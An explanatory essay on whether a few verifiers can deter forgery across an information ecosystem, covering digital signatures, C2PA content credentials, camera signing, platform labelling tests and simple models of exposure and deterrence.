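# Whether a small minority of verifiers can keep a whole information ecosystem honest

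## What the claim says and what checking a signed original involves

An information ecosystem is the body of statements, pictures, recordings and documents that a public relies on, and the people who issue, share and read them. Most people check very little of what reaches them. Many proposals against forgery are based on the view that this does little harm. The reasoning is that if a few people compare what circulates with a reliable original, forgers will expect to be exposed and hold back, which benefits everyone, including people who never check anything.

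Suppose a million people see a forged video of a government minister. The ministry digitally signs every real video it publishes. One viewer, a reporter, looks up the signed video of the same speech, plays the two side by side and finds that the forgery contains words the minister never said. The claim is that her check also protects the other 999,999 viewers, who do nothing.

Much of this already happens, mostly without signatures. In November 2026, a video circulated on Indian social media in which the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told soldiers he knew their morale was very low. Anika K (2026), in *Video of Rajnath Singh Talking About 'Low Morale' in Indian Army*, a fact-check for the news site The Quint, traced the footage to a news agency's report of a Diwali speech at a war memorial in Sikkim. A longer version on Singh's official YouTube account contained nothing about low morale.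 K had to trust that the agency and the account had published the real speech. A signature would let a checker confirm the source from the file itself, and governments have begun to try this. In October 2026, the British government announced a trial of origin labels on some of its digital content, which anyone, including journalists and fact-checkers, can inspect with free tools (Government Communications, *Content Credentials*). *Countering AI disinformation and deep fakes with digital signatures*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that news publishers should sign their original stories, photographs and video too. A commenter there adds that readers need not check signatures themselves if they have proxies they trust to do it.

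### Hashes, keys and signatures

A digital signature is a string of numbers that a computer calculates from a file's contents and a secret that only the signer holds.

The calculation uses a *hash* of the file's contents. A hash function turns a file of any size, such as a two-hour video or a one-line memo, into a short number of fixed length. Changing even one pixel of the video changes the number. The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for federal agencies, lists two properties that a good hash function needs. Nobody should be able, with any feasible amount of computing, to find a file that produces a hash chosen in advance, or two different files that produce the same hash. Two files with the same hash are therefore identical for practical purposes.

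A hash alone would not help the reporter much. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Attributes* (2024) compares a hash to the numbered plastic seal on a truck. The shipper notes the serial number and sends it ahead, and the receiver checks it against the seal on the door. If the driver carries the paperwork as well as the cargo, he can cut the seal, fit another and change the number on the form. Whoever forges the minister's video can likewise compute the forgery's hash and send the two together, so something has to tie the hash to the ministry.

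The ministry's computer generates a matched pair of large numbers, called keys. The ministry signs with the *private key*, which it keeps secret, and everyone else uses the *public key* to check the signature. The ACLU, the American civil-liberties organisation, calls them the "signing key" and the "verification key", which are perhaps clearer names.

RSA, the oldest of the three methods that NIST approves, can be illustrated with small numbers. Suppose the ministry picks two secret primes, 5 and 11, and publishes their product, 55, together with the number 3 as its public key. Its private key is 7, which it can work out because 3 × 7 = 21 is one more than 20, the least common multiple of 5 − 1 and 11 − 1. To find the 7 this way, an outsider must first factor 55.

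Now say the video's hash is 8. To sign, the ministry raises 8 to the power 7, which gives 2,097,152, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, 2. That 2 is the signature. To check it, the reporter raises 2 to the power 3 and gets 8, which matches the hash of the file in her hands. If someone had altered the video so that it hashed to 9, her sum would still give 8, and the check would fail. In general, with hash *h*, product *n*, public number *e* and private number *d*:

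- signing: *s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*
- checking: does *s*^*e* mod *n* equal *h*?

Anyone can split 55. NIST requires a product of at least 2048 bits, which is more than 600 digits, and real systems also pad the hash in a prescribed way before they sign it. (NIST does not expect any of the three methods to withstand a large quantum computer.)

The full procedure has a few more steps than the arithmetic:

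1. The ministry generates its key pair and locks the private key away. It then proves its identity to a *certification authority*, a trusted body that issues a signed certificate tying the public key to the ministry's name.
2. For each video it releases, its software computes the hash, combines it with the private key to make the signature, and attaches the signature to the file.
3. The reporter obtains the file, the signature and the public key. She takes the key from the certificate or from the ministry, never on the word of whoever forwarded the video.
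4. Her software hashes the file as she received it, using the same hash function, and tests the signature against that hash and the public key.
5. She, or her software, confirms that the key really was the ministry's when it signed.

The last step, confirming that the key belongs to the claimed signer, is easy to skip, but the rest of the check depends on it. In NIST's example, anyone can generate a key pair, sign a message and announce that the signer was the President of the United States. That signature will pass the mathematical check, so a faker who cannot forge the President's signature can still try to pass off another key as the President's.

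### What a valid signature shows

According to NIST's project page *Digital Signatures*, a signature gives assurance that the claimed signer signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. Both depend on more than the mathematics. The ministry must have kept its private key secret, its device must sign exactly what the press officer sees on the screen, and the register that links keys to names must be correct.

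Under those conditions, if the reporter receives an intact signed video from a stranger, she can check it as if she had downloaded it from the ministry, so she does not have to trust the stranger. The signer also cannot deny issuing the file, because anyone who checks the signature can show it to a court or an editor as evidence.

A valid signature does not show that the content is true. *Is Authenticity an Effective Antidote to Misinformation?*, a paper accepted in November 2025, gives the example of "1+1=3", which anybody can sign with an authentic signature. A minister can read out false unemployment figures in a properly signed video. The ministry can also cut an awkward sentence from the speech before signing it, and the signature then authenticates the cut version. As a commenter on the LessWrong proposal points out, a disinformation outlet can call itself a trusted news source and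 sign its output under its own name.

According to NIST, a failed check shows only that the signature does not verify for this file with this key, and it permits no inference about whether the data is correct. A viewer who innocently trims ten seconds off a real ministry video changes its hash, so the signature no longer verifies. Screenshots and excerpts, which make up much of what people share, also lose the signature or break it.

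In the opening case, the forged video most likely carries no ministry signature, so the reporter has no signature on it to test. Instead, she finds the signed original of the same speech, confirms that the ministry issued it, and compares the two. Where no original exists, for example because the forgery shows a private conversation, she can only argue from the missing signature. *Is Authenticity an Effective Antidote to Misinformation?* criticizes Jacobs's 2024 proposal for signing nearly everything online. Jacobs argues that if an institution signs all its messages, a message without its signature cannot have come from it. This inference holds only if the institution signs every message. It also doesn't cover footage the institution never meant to release, such as a whistleblower's recording, which may be unsigned but genuine.

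### Faker, checker, audience, enforcer

Every version of the claim involves four roles. The *faker* issues a false or forged item, or is tempted to. The *checker* is a person, organisation or program that tests the item against evidence. The *audience* is everyone who sees the item without testing it. The *enforcer* is someone who can punish a faker who is caught, such as a court, an employer, an editor, voters or, for websites, a browser maker.

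In the opening case the reporter is the checker and the other 999,999 viewers are the audience. The faker is still anonymous, and no enforcer has appeared yet, though someone often has to call one in. When a doctored video of India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, circulated in July 2026, he could expose the fake himself, but he needed the police and the courts to punish its maker. He went to the police, who registered a case, and Prokerala's *Piyush Goyal files police complaint over AI-generated deepfake video* quotes him promising strict legal action against anyone who made the video, circulated it or knowingly promoted it.

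The roles describe what someone does in a given case, so the same person or institution can take on more than one. An editor who catches a correspondent inventing quotations and dismisses him is both checker and enforcer. A ministry that signs a false statement is the faker, even though its signature is genuine.

### Correction and deterrence

A few checkers could protect everyone else in two quite different ways, and proposals often slide from one to the other.

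*Correction* works on the audience after the fake is out. The checker tells people about the forgery, and those who hear stop believing it or are already warned when they see it. On 3 December 2026 India's foreign ministry stamped the word "fake" across a screenshot of a video that showed the European Union's ambassador criticising India. The EU's delegation posted its own warning, according to Prokerala's *MEA debunks fake video featuring EU Ambassador, warns against AI-generated content* (2026). Correction needs no enforcer and works even if no one identifies the faker, but it protects only the people it reaches. If the reporter publishes her finding and 200,000 of the million viewers see it, the other 800,000 are no better off, and some of the 200,000 may not believe her.

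*Deterrence* acts on the faker before the fake is released. Someone considering forging the minister's speech expects a checker to compare it with the signed original, decides that exposure would do them more harm than the forgery would do them good, and drops the idea. The audience need not hear of any check or even know that checkers exist. One person in a million could conceivably protect all the others this way. The claim is attractive because this protection depends on what the faker fears, not on how many people the reporter can reach.

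In the opening case, though, the video is already on a million phones. Whatever its maker knew about signatures and reporters did not deter him, so the most her check can do for these viewers is correct them. It may still deter the next forger, if this one suffered consequences and the next one learns of them. The argument from one check to everyone's safety therefore rests on five premises, from the premise that a check can settle the matter to the premise that the faker loses more than the fake gains.

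In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), the philosopher Regina Rini draws much the same distinction for sound and video recordings, which she sees as a check on what people say. Recordings provide "acute correction" when someone plays a tape that contradicts a speaker, as Richard Nixon's own tape did in 1974 after months of denials about the Watergate cover-up. They provide "passive regulation" when speakers take care because a tape might exist. Rini thinks passive regulation is more important. One of her examples is from 2017, when Donald Trump hinted that he had recordings of his conversations with James Comey, the FBI director he had just fired, then said a month later that he had none. On Rini's reading, the episode helped Comey's credibility because a man who knew about Nixon's tapes and thought he might have been recorded had good reason to tell the truth, even though nobody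 checked a recording.

The messaging service WhatsApp is a working system built on the same reasoning. Each user's phone has a key pair, and WhatsApp's server hands out the public keys. A dishonest server could substitute its own key, then intercept and read the messages. Users can catch this by comparing a "safety number" with the person they are writing to. In 2017 a newspaper described WhatsApp's handling of changed keys as a backdoor, and moxie0 (2017), in *There is no WhatsApp 'backdoor'*, replied on behalf of the makers of the encryption protocol that WhatsApp uses. He grants that probably not every user compares the numbers, but argues that the server has no information about which users do, so any interception would "risk getting caught by users who verify keys".

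The app deliberately hides from the server which users have switched on the warnings. Some critics wanted it to halt a conversation whenever a key changed, until the user had verified the new one. According to moxie0, that would have revealed to the server who had the warnings on, and so whom it could safely spy on. On this account, a minority of checkers protects the majority only as long as the faker cannot tell who the checkers are. The forger of the minister's video faces a similar risk if he cannot tell which of his million viewers is the reporter, but a much smaller one if he can keep the video away from her.

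### Few fakes issued, or few believed

An information ecosystem can be called honest because people issue few fakes or because people believe few of the fakes that others issue. Deterrence is meant to reduce the number of fakes issued, and correction is meant to reduce belief in them. A society can have few fakes or little belief in them without having both. For example, forged videos of ministers might appear hourly and fool nobody, or only one might appear in ten years and the whole country might believe it.

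Philosophers have argued over how hearers' vigilance and speakers' honesty are connected in ordinary conversation. Michaelian (2013), in *The Evolution of Testimony*, asks why people can mostly rely on what others tell them, given that lying is easy. He concludes that it is mainly because most speakers are honest to begin with. He thinks hearers' vigilance filters out rather few lies, since research finds that people are bad at detecting them. *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013), a reply by one of the researchers he was criticising, argues that speakers' honesty is itself largely an effect of hearers' vigilance.

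If the reply is right, counting the lies that hearers catch will understate what their vigilance achieves, because the count leaves out the lies that speakers decided not to risk. Judging the reporter's worth by the number of forgeries she exposes would understate it for the same reason. The claim about her is also much bolder than the one in the reply, because it relies entirely on one viewer in a million, while the reply concerns the vigilance of hearers in general.

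## The argument in five premises, with its arithmetic

The argument that one reporter protects a million viewers has five premises. Each premise below comes with a case in which it fails and a forger can keep forging.

1. *A check can settle the matter.* In 1920 Arthur Conan Doyle, the creator of Sherlock Holmes, vouched in print for photographs of fairies that two girls in Yorkshire had taken. As Rini tells the story, Kodak's technicians found no sign of faking but would not certify the pictures, and an investigator who tested one girl's drawing thought her fairies too poor to match. Sixty years later the women admitted that they had posed cardboard drawings.
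2. *Someone checks.* The ministry's signed original is on its website, and comparing it with the forgery would take ten minutes. Every newsroom assumes that another has already done so.
3. *The checker sees what everyone else gets.* A forger pays for advertisements that show the false video to pensioners in one district. The reporter checks every video she comes across, but she never comes across this one.
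4. *The finding reaches people who can act.* The reporter proves the forgery on Monday, and her editor holds the story until after Thursday's election.
5. *The faker loses more than the fake gains.* In January 2018 someone on a Reddit forum asked for a fake video of Ramzan Kadyrov, the governor of Chechnya, with another man. The request, which Rini reproduces, predicted: "Everyone will know it's fake, but his reputation will be done." Apparently nobody made the video. If the prediction was right, exposure would have cost the forger nothing he cared about.

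If all five premises hold, anyone considering issuing a fake expects to lose by it, so no fake appears and people who never check are safe. A strong premise can't make up for a missing one. For example, an unbreakable signature deters nobody if no one looks at it, and even a thousand diligent reporters won't deter forgers who suffer nothing when caught.

### Where the argument comes from

Philosophers and political scientists worked out parts of this argument long before AI-made video was a concern. They were mostly answering other questions, so they could assume some of the premises.

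In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), the philosopher Hilary Putnam asks how a word can refer to the right things when most people who use it cannot identify them. He says he cannot tell an elm from a beech, yet when he says "elm" he means elms. He explains this by a "division of linguistic labor". Some people wear gold wedding rings, others sell them, and a few can tell whether a ring is really gold. Everyone else can talk about gold, and buy it, by relying on those few.

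This is an early and clear statement that a few testers can serve a whole community. But Putnam requires that selling fake gold be uncommon and that anyone in doubt be able to consult an expert easily. The argument about forgers is supposed to prove the first condition. Putnam could assume it because his subject was meaning, not fraud, so his account is not evidence that a few testers keep jewellers honest. The ring buyer can also take the very object he doubts to the expert, which the viewer of a video may not be able to do.

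The argument's account of deterrence starts with *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), which answered the complaint that the US Congress neglects to supervise federal agencies. The paper distinguished two kinds of oversight, summarised in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress itself looks for trouble by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings, which takes considerable resources. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up a system that lets citizens and interest groups watch the agencies on its behalf. An observer who sees few patrols might wrongly conclude that Congress has lost control. According to Bawn, in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, the prospect of an alarm alone can deter some misbehaviour.

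Two of the premises hold almost automatically in this setting. The people who raise the alarm have a reason to look, because the agency's decisions affect them, and Congress has the power to act on what they report. The drawback, as Bawn points out, is that Congress then relies on reports from interested parties. Fire alarms also work only where someone notices the harm. Viewers fooled by a forged video don't notice it, but the minister shown in the video does. Piyush Goyal acted as a fire alarm in this sense when he exposed the doctored video of himself and went to the police.

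*Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) described a field split between scholars who assumed that expert officials would mislead legislators and scholars who assumed that oversight would prevent it. Lupia and McCubbins then wrote *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), a book about when a listener can trust a speaker. *Models from: The Democratic Dilemma* (Lupia, 2004) sets out the book's main model.

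A voter has to choose between two options, and a speaker tells her which is better. She is unsure whether he knows the answer and whether he shares her interests. If she has nothing else to judge him by, he can persuade her only if she thinks their interests more likely than not agree and sees at least some chance that he knows the answer. Lupia then adds outside forces, including a penalty for any false statement and verification, which gives the voter the truth in place of whatever the speaker said with probability *v*.

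Suppose the speaker certainly knows which of two options is better, each is equally likely to be the better one, and the voter thinks there is only a 30% chance that he shares her interests. If he doesn't share them, he lies. Without verification, she would be right 30% of the time by following his advice, which is worse than tossing a coin. With verification, she is right with probability *v* + (1 − *v*) × 0.3. Once *v* exceeds about 29%, following his advice is better than tossing a coin, even though she distrusts him. At *v* = 50%, she is right 65% of the time.

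The man has not become more honest. If nobody verifies his lie, the voter makes the choice the man wants, and if somebody checks it, he is no worse off than if he had told the truth. In this model, verification alone can correct a lie, but deterring lies also requires a penalty. Courts use both. A review of *The Democratic Dilemma* gives the example of jurors, who tend to believe witnesses they have never met because lawyers cross-examine those witnesses and because lying under oath is a crime.

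Lupia and McCubbins tested the model by paying people a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. Another participant advised them, and hidden rolls of a die decided whether this adviser knew the result and whether he profited from their success. The model predicted that advice would persuade and help people when penalties or verification were strong enough, and Lupia reports that people chose competently in a range of such experiments. In *Nothing But the Truth*, Boudreau and McCubbins had rival experts advise mock jurors. Competition alone made the experts truthful enough to improve the jurors' decisions, which game theory had not predicted, and penalties or a threat of verification improved those decisions further.

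These experiments support the claim that checking leads to better-informed listeners and, when combined with penalties, to honest speakers. They are not evidence that anyone will do the checking, because the experimenters supplied it.

### Recordings as a backstop, and a reply

Rini applies the same reasoning to everyday speech and calls the effect "passive regulation." People who say false things become known as liars or idiots, and a recording makes that reputation harder to escape. She limits the effect to public events because most people do not expect anyone to record them at home.

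Rini has little evidence that the effect is large. She suspects that people mislead each other less than they did before recording became widespread, but she offers no measurement. In two of her own cases, recordings exposed false denials that the risk of being recorded had not prevented. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager had grabbed a reporter's arm, and said that none of the more than 100 cameras and reporters present had captured it. Reporters then found two videos that had. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, denied sexually harassing a journalist who had recorded him. He said he could not recognise his own voice, and soon had to resign. Rini accepts that the risk of being recorded does not always work, and, as with hearers' vigilance, nobody can count the lies it prevents.

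She worries most that convincing fakes will end the effect. In what she calls a "backstop crisis", a genuine recording emerges, the speaker says it is a deepfake, and the public divides along party lines. After several of these, she expects people to trust a recording no more than they trust whoever made it, as they would with a painting. Speakers would then have less to fear from being recorded, because checking the recording would no longer settle the dispute.

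Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, objects that recordings never had this independent authority. People trust news photographs because they trust the practice that produces them. He quotes the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who says that in this practice manipulation "is unprofessional, and is punished". He supports this with history. In 1871 the portrait photographer Eugène Appert put the heads of real Communards on the bodies of actors to make montages of atrocities by the Paris Commune, which he presented as genuine. Newspapers of the period routinely retouched their pictures, and in 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that everybody faked. Press photographers later made accuracy part of their professional identity, and "faker" became an insult. Manipulation in the news became rarer, although photographs had not become any harder to fake.

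On this view, deepfakes make recordings somewhat less reliable, as earlier tricks did, without causing a collapse. Habgood-Coote also suggests that people may be able to check witnesses against one another without a recording. Sorell's *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* (2022) disputes Rini's forecast on other grounds, arguing that deepfake technology is not especially well suited to producing believable political misinformation. Sorell was judging the technology of 2022, so this argument is probably weaker now than Habgood-Coote's, which does not depend on how good the fakes are.

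His history does count against Rini. If the authority of pictures came simply from how cameras work, the press would not have needed to reform. But the punishment he relies on, such as dismissal by an agency, only works on people who have a profession to lose, which excludes anonymous accounts. Photographers' norms also don't restrain a politician who calls a genuine recording fake. So he gives good reason to doubt that trust in news photography will collapse, but much less reason to think that forgers outside the profession will hold back.

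### How likely is exposure?

The first four premises together give the chance that a given fake is exposed and someone acts on the exposure. Suppose *n* people receive the fake and each checks it with probability *f*. A check catches the fake with probability *d*, and someone acts on the finding with probability *r*.

The chance that any one recipient brings the faker down is *f* × *d* × *r*, so the chance that this recipient does not is 1 − *fdr*. If the recipients act independently, the chance that none of the *n* does is (1 − *fdr*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of exposure is whatever remains:

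*P* = 1 − (1 − *fdr*)^*n*

Suppose one person in a thousand is a checker, and assume for now that checks never fail and that someone always acts on them, so *f* = 0.001 and *d* = *r* = 1.

| People who receive the fake | Checkers among them, on average | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

The share of checkers is the same in every row, yet the chance of exposure ranges from near certainty to almost zero, because it depends on how many checkers each fake reaches. If one person in ten checked, a fake sent to only 100 people would also reach ten checkers on average and be just as likely to be exposed. If only one person in a million checks, a video that reaches a million people still has a 63% chance of reaching at least one checker.

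This is why the claim sounds much more plausible for a viral video than for a letter or an answer that an AI system writes for a single user. If a sender writes a different false letter to each of 10,000 people, about ten of them will check, and they will expose only their own ten letters. The other 9,990 or so go undetected unless someone can connect them to the same sender.

Missed fakes and ignored findings lower the chance of exposure just as a shortage of checkers does, because the formula depends only on the product *fdr*. If half of all checks miss the fake (*d* = 0.5) and people act on only one finding in five (*r* = 0.2), the chance of exposure with 10,000 recipients falls from 99.995% to 63%. In these terms, Rini fears that *d* will collapse for recordings, while Habgood-Coote expects a modest fall, which a few more checkers could offset.

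The assumption that recipients act independently does a great deal of work, and it is often false. Suppose that all the checkers use the same detection software, which recognises half of all fakes, and that all of them report to the same editor, who publishes one such finding in five. If the software misses a fake, it misses it for everyone, and a tenth checker adds nothing to the first. The same goes for the editor's refusal. The formula becomes

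*P* = *d* × *r* × (1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*)

which can never exceed *d* × *r*, or 10% in this example, however many people check. With separate tools and separate editors it was 63%.

Checkers also tend to gather in the same places. In a hundred online groups of 10,000 members each, for example, all 1,000 checkers might belong to one group full of journalists. One member in a thousand would still be a checker, but a forger who posted in one group at random would have a 1% chance of exposure instead of 99.995%, and a forger who knew which group to avoid would have none. A survey that counted checkers in the whole population would give the same result whether they were spread evenly or gathered in one group.

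The value of *f* may also change, because people decide whether to check. Researchers have studied what would make them check, in work on the few buyers who read contracts and on games between checkers and cheats.

### When does faking stop paying?

Exposure deters a faker only if the faker loses enough from it. Let *G* be what the faker would gain, in money, votes or anything else the faker values, if nobody ever exposed the fake. Let *s* be the share of *G* gained before exposure, and *L* the additional loss exposure causes, such as a fine, a lost job or a ruined reputation.

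With probability 1 − *P* the faker keeps the whole of *G*. With probability *P* the faker keeps only *sG* and pays *L*. The expected profit is therefore

(1 − *P*)*G* + *P*(*sG* − *L*) = *G* − *P*((1 − *s*)*G* + *L*)

and it turns negative when

*P* > *G* / ((1 − *s*)*G* + *L*)

Suppose a fake is worth 100 and earns 80 of that before anyone can expose it, so *G* = 100 and *s* = 0.8. If exposure brings a further loss of 400, the threshold is 100 / (20 + 400), or about 24%, so a faker facing a one-in-four chance of exposure should give up. If the further loss is only 50, the threshold is 100 / (20 + 50), or about 1.43. A probability can't exceed 1, so even certain exposure doesn't deter the faker, who keeps 80, loses 50 and still makes a net gain of 30.

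In general, exposure can deter a faker only when the punishment, *L*, exceeds what he has already gained, *sG*. An anonymous forger whom nobody can trace has an *L* of zero, so no amount of checking can deter him. It can only cut his gains short. The Kadyrov request is an even harder case, because its author expected the damage to survive exposure in full, which makes *s* equal to 1.

Faster exposure can partly replace harsher punishment. In the example with the small penalty, if checkers exposed the faker after a gain of only 20, the threshold would fall from 143% to 77%, which is demanding but possible. For a forged video released the night before an election, nearly all the gain may arrive within hours, in which case only a heavy punishment afterwards can deter the faker.

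Together, the two formulas give the smallest audience at which a minority of checkers deters a forger. With one perfect checker per thousand people and the 24% threshold, a fake is not worth sending to 272 or more people. It is still worth sending to fewer, so instead of sending one video to 10,000 people, a forger might do better to send a different one to each of a hundred groups of 100, provided nobody can connect the videos. To deter a fake sent to only one person, 24% of all people would have to be checkers, which is no longer a small minority.

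The faker acts on a guess about *P*, and the guess may be wrong. Fukuda presumably thought it very unlikely that the journalist had recorded him. Checkers whom nobody knows about can expose fakes but cannot deter fakers. A false belief that checkers exist can deter fakers, at least until someone tries a fake and isn't caught.

A faker who stops lying may also turn to something worse. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) models a sender, such as a government, that tries to influence a public able to verify its claims with some effort. As verification gets easier, the sender moves from persuasion to falsifying the results that people observe, for example by padding counts. Once verification is easy enough, the sender turns to repression, which changes what people do regardless of what they believe. For example, a government that can no longer lie successfully about the size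 of a protest might ban the protest.

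## Signed photographs and video: what a check can settle

Photographs and video should be a good case for the premise that a check can settle the matter, because camera makers, software companies and AI developers already share a standard for signing them. The standard is called C2PA, after the industry group that publishes it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The signed records, called *Content Credentials*, use ordinary digital signatures but cover a file's history as well as its contents.

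### From the camera to the viewer

Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of the minister at a war memorial, using a camera that supports the standard. The camera writes a *manifest*, a bundle of signed data normally stored inside the image file. C2PA (2025) divides it into three parts. The *assertions* are statements about the picture, such as when the camera took it. The *claim* ties those statements to the signer, and the *signature* makes any later change to them detectable. Every manifest must contain at least two assertions. One lists what the signer did to the picture, such as "created" or "edited". The other ties the manifest to this picture, usually with a hash, so that nobody can attach the manifest to a different picture.

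The hash need not cover the whole file. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a security analysis, points out that the standard allows an "exclusion range" and that checking software won't detect changes there. It argues that a sound system would detect a change to any bit, including those in metadata outside the manifest.

The camera also needs a certificate, the same kind that websites use, to show whose key it signs with. C2PA keeps a list of authorities it trusts to issue these certificates, and checking software treats a signer as trusted only if the certificate traces back to an authority on that list. The certificate also records how secure the authority judged the camera or program to be.

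If the photographer crops the picture, her editing program checks the original's manifest and records the result. It then writes a second manifest that lists the crop and includes the original as an "ingredient". An editor who combines two pictures gets a manifest with both as ingredients, and an AI generator can list the user's prompt as one. Someone who opens the final picture can trace it back through each version to the camera.

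That history may have gaps. If someone retouches the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard, the next program can still add a valid manifest, and the viewer has to rely on whoever signed that manifest. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that checking a signature cannot reveal events that nobody recorded.

Websites often discard the manifest when they resize a picture. A signer can make it recoverable by storing a copy online and hiding an identifier in the pixels as an invisible watermark. Software can also search for the copy using the picture's *fingerprint*, a summary that stays much the same after resizing. Because a fingerprint may match a similar picture, C2PA recommends that a person look at the result.

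### Who writes credentials and who shows them

Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera with credentials in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?* reports that Sony launched video signing in October 2025. But Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, its service for individual photographers, still covered only photos in December 2026.

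Google builds the standard into its Pixel phones. Apple instead introduced its own system, Reference Image, for the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. Gregory (2026) explains in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that the sensor signs the raw image before any processing, with a key that never leaves the sensor. If the owner later wants proof, Apple's servers check the signature, process the data just enough to make a viewable picture, and sign the result. The owner can show this picture next to the edited photo, much as photographers once showed the negative.

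But owners have to switch the mode on before they take the picture. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026) adds that the feature was unavailable in China at launch, and users in the EU could view such images but not take them.

OpenAI has put credentials on generated images since 2024. Its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced an invisible watermark and a public tool that checks for both the credentials and the watermark. If the tool finds neither, it gives no verdict, because someone may have removed them.

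Social media platforms are the weakest part of the chain. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora app, confirmed that it contained credentials and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was "altered or synthetic", in a description that users had to click to see.

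In another test that October, Indicator, a news site, published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them (33%). Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos. According to its *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what it posted there, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 images out of 105. The results depended heavily on which generator made the content and which platform it was posted on. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. But LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed images from Meta AI that Meta's own Instagram recognised.

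Nobody in these tests tried to avoid a label. A forger can pick a generator that adds no credentials, or remove them before posting, so platforms presumably label a smaller share of deliberate fakes than they did in the tests.

The reporter checking the minister's speech can download the signed original from the ministry, so it hardly matters to her that a platform's copy has been stripped of its signature. The missing signature matters a lot if she wants to check a stranger's photograph and can find only the platform's copy.

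### What viewers make of the labels

Most viewers never open a manifest, so at best they see a label. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reviews earlier experiments on whether labels work. In one, every label design led people to believe that the content was AI-generated or edited, though none changed how much they engaged with it. In two others, warnings made people more sceptical of the videos they saw, whether or not those were deepfakes. Labels can therefore change what people believe without making them better at telling real from fake.

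People also have little basis for rejecting a wrong label. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) recorded people's brain activity and eye movements as they looked at faces for four seconds each. Neither measure differed clearly between real and AI-generated faces. The paper also cites earlier research in which people often treated content without a warning as verified. Rules such as the EU's AI Act could encourage that habit, because they require companies to mark synthetic content while real content generally stays unmarked. If a platform labels half of its AI videos, viewers may trust the other half more than if it had labeled none.

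### What a missing signature shows

Most genuine photographs and videos are unsigned, so a missing signature is usually weak evidence of forgery. How weak depends on *c*, the share of genuine items that still carry a signature when they reach the viewer. Suppose one video in ten is fake and no fake has valid credentials. The chance that an unsigned video is fake is then

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − *c*))

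If 2% of genuine videos carry credentials, an unsigned video has a 10.2% chance of being fake, barely more than the viewer's initial estimate of 10%. If 95% do, the chance is 69%, and if all do, an unsigned video is certainly fake.

Far less than 95% of the world's photographs and video is signed, but a single institution can reach 100% for its own announcements by signing everything it releases. Elsewhere, a signature is mainly useful for confirming genuine material.

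Gillmor and Stanley of the ACLU fear that people will dismiss unsigned material anyway. Someone in a poor neighbourhood who films police abuse on an old phone might find that nobody trusts the video. This problem would shrink if cheap phones signed everything by default, but Apple launched Reference Image only on its Pro models and made it optional.

### Recordings that nobody agreed to sign

Some signing schemes work only if the speaker consents, so they can cover a minister's speech but not a secret recording of him taking a bribe, which he won't sign. *WordSig* (Critch, 2022) proposes one such scheme. The speaker keeps a phone in view of the cameras while it displays a series of QR codes. Each code contains about two seconds of the speaker's words and a signature for the previous two seconds. Anyone who later sees the video, on any platform, can scan the codes and compare them with what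 the speaker appears to say.

Critch intended this design to stop editors from taking words out of context. But in the published algorithm, each signature covers only its own two seconds of words, so a forger could rearrange the segments and draw new codes to match. Signing each segment together with the previous signature would fix this. The signatures also cover only the words. If a police chief points to a man beside her and says "This man is not a fugitive", a forger can replace the man with someone else and her signature will still be valid.

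Critch accepts that the method does nothing about videos made to accuse or embarrass people, since nobody in such a video would hold up a code. He leaves those to detection software.

Camera signatures partly solve this, because only the person holding the camera has to be willing to sign. A whistleblower's phone could sign a picture of the minister taking the money. Gregory explains that every Reference Image carries the same Apple signature and no link to a person, so she might not have to reveal who she is. She would still need the right phone, with the right mode switched on, and a photograph would not capture what anyone said.

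Signatures can confirm that some leaks are real, but they can't expose forged ones, because a forger will leave the file unsigned and perhaps claim that the source's phone was too old to sign it.

### Cameras that sign a fake

A forger can also play a fake video on a good monitor and film it with a signing camera, which will sign the recording as it would any other. Gillmor and Stanley call this the "analog hole". For still images, Sony has a depth check that can tell a real three-dimensional subject from a flat screen. Some specialised camera apps have long checked for filmed screens too. Apple runs a fraud check on the raw sensor data but, according to Gregory, its technical paper doesn't specify whether that check covers pictures of screens.

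A forger who steals a camera's signing key, or finds a flaw in its software, can sign a fake without photographing it on a monitor. In September 2025, the photographer Adam Horshack got his own Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued. But PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the available checking programs did not look for revoked certificates unless the user told them to. With the default settings, the picture still passed as authentic, so having more reporters check it with those settings would not have exposed the forgery.

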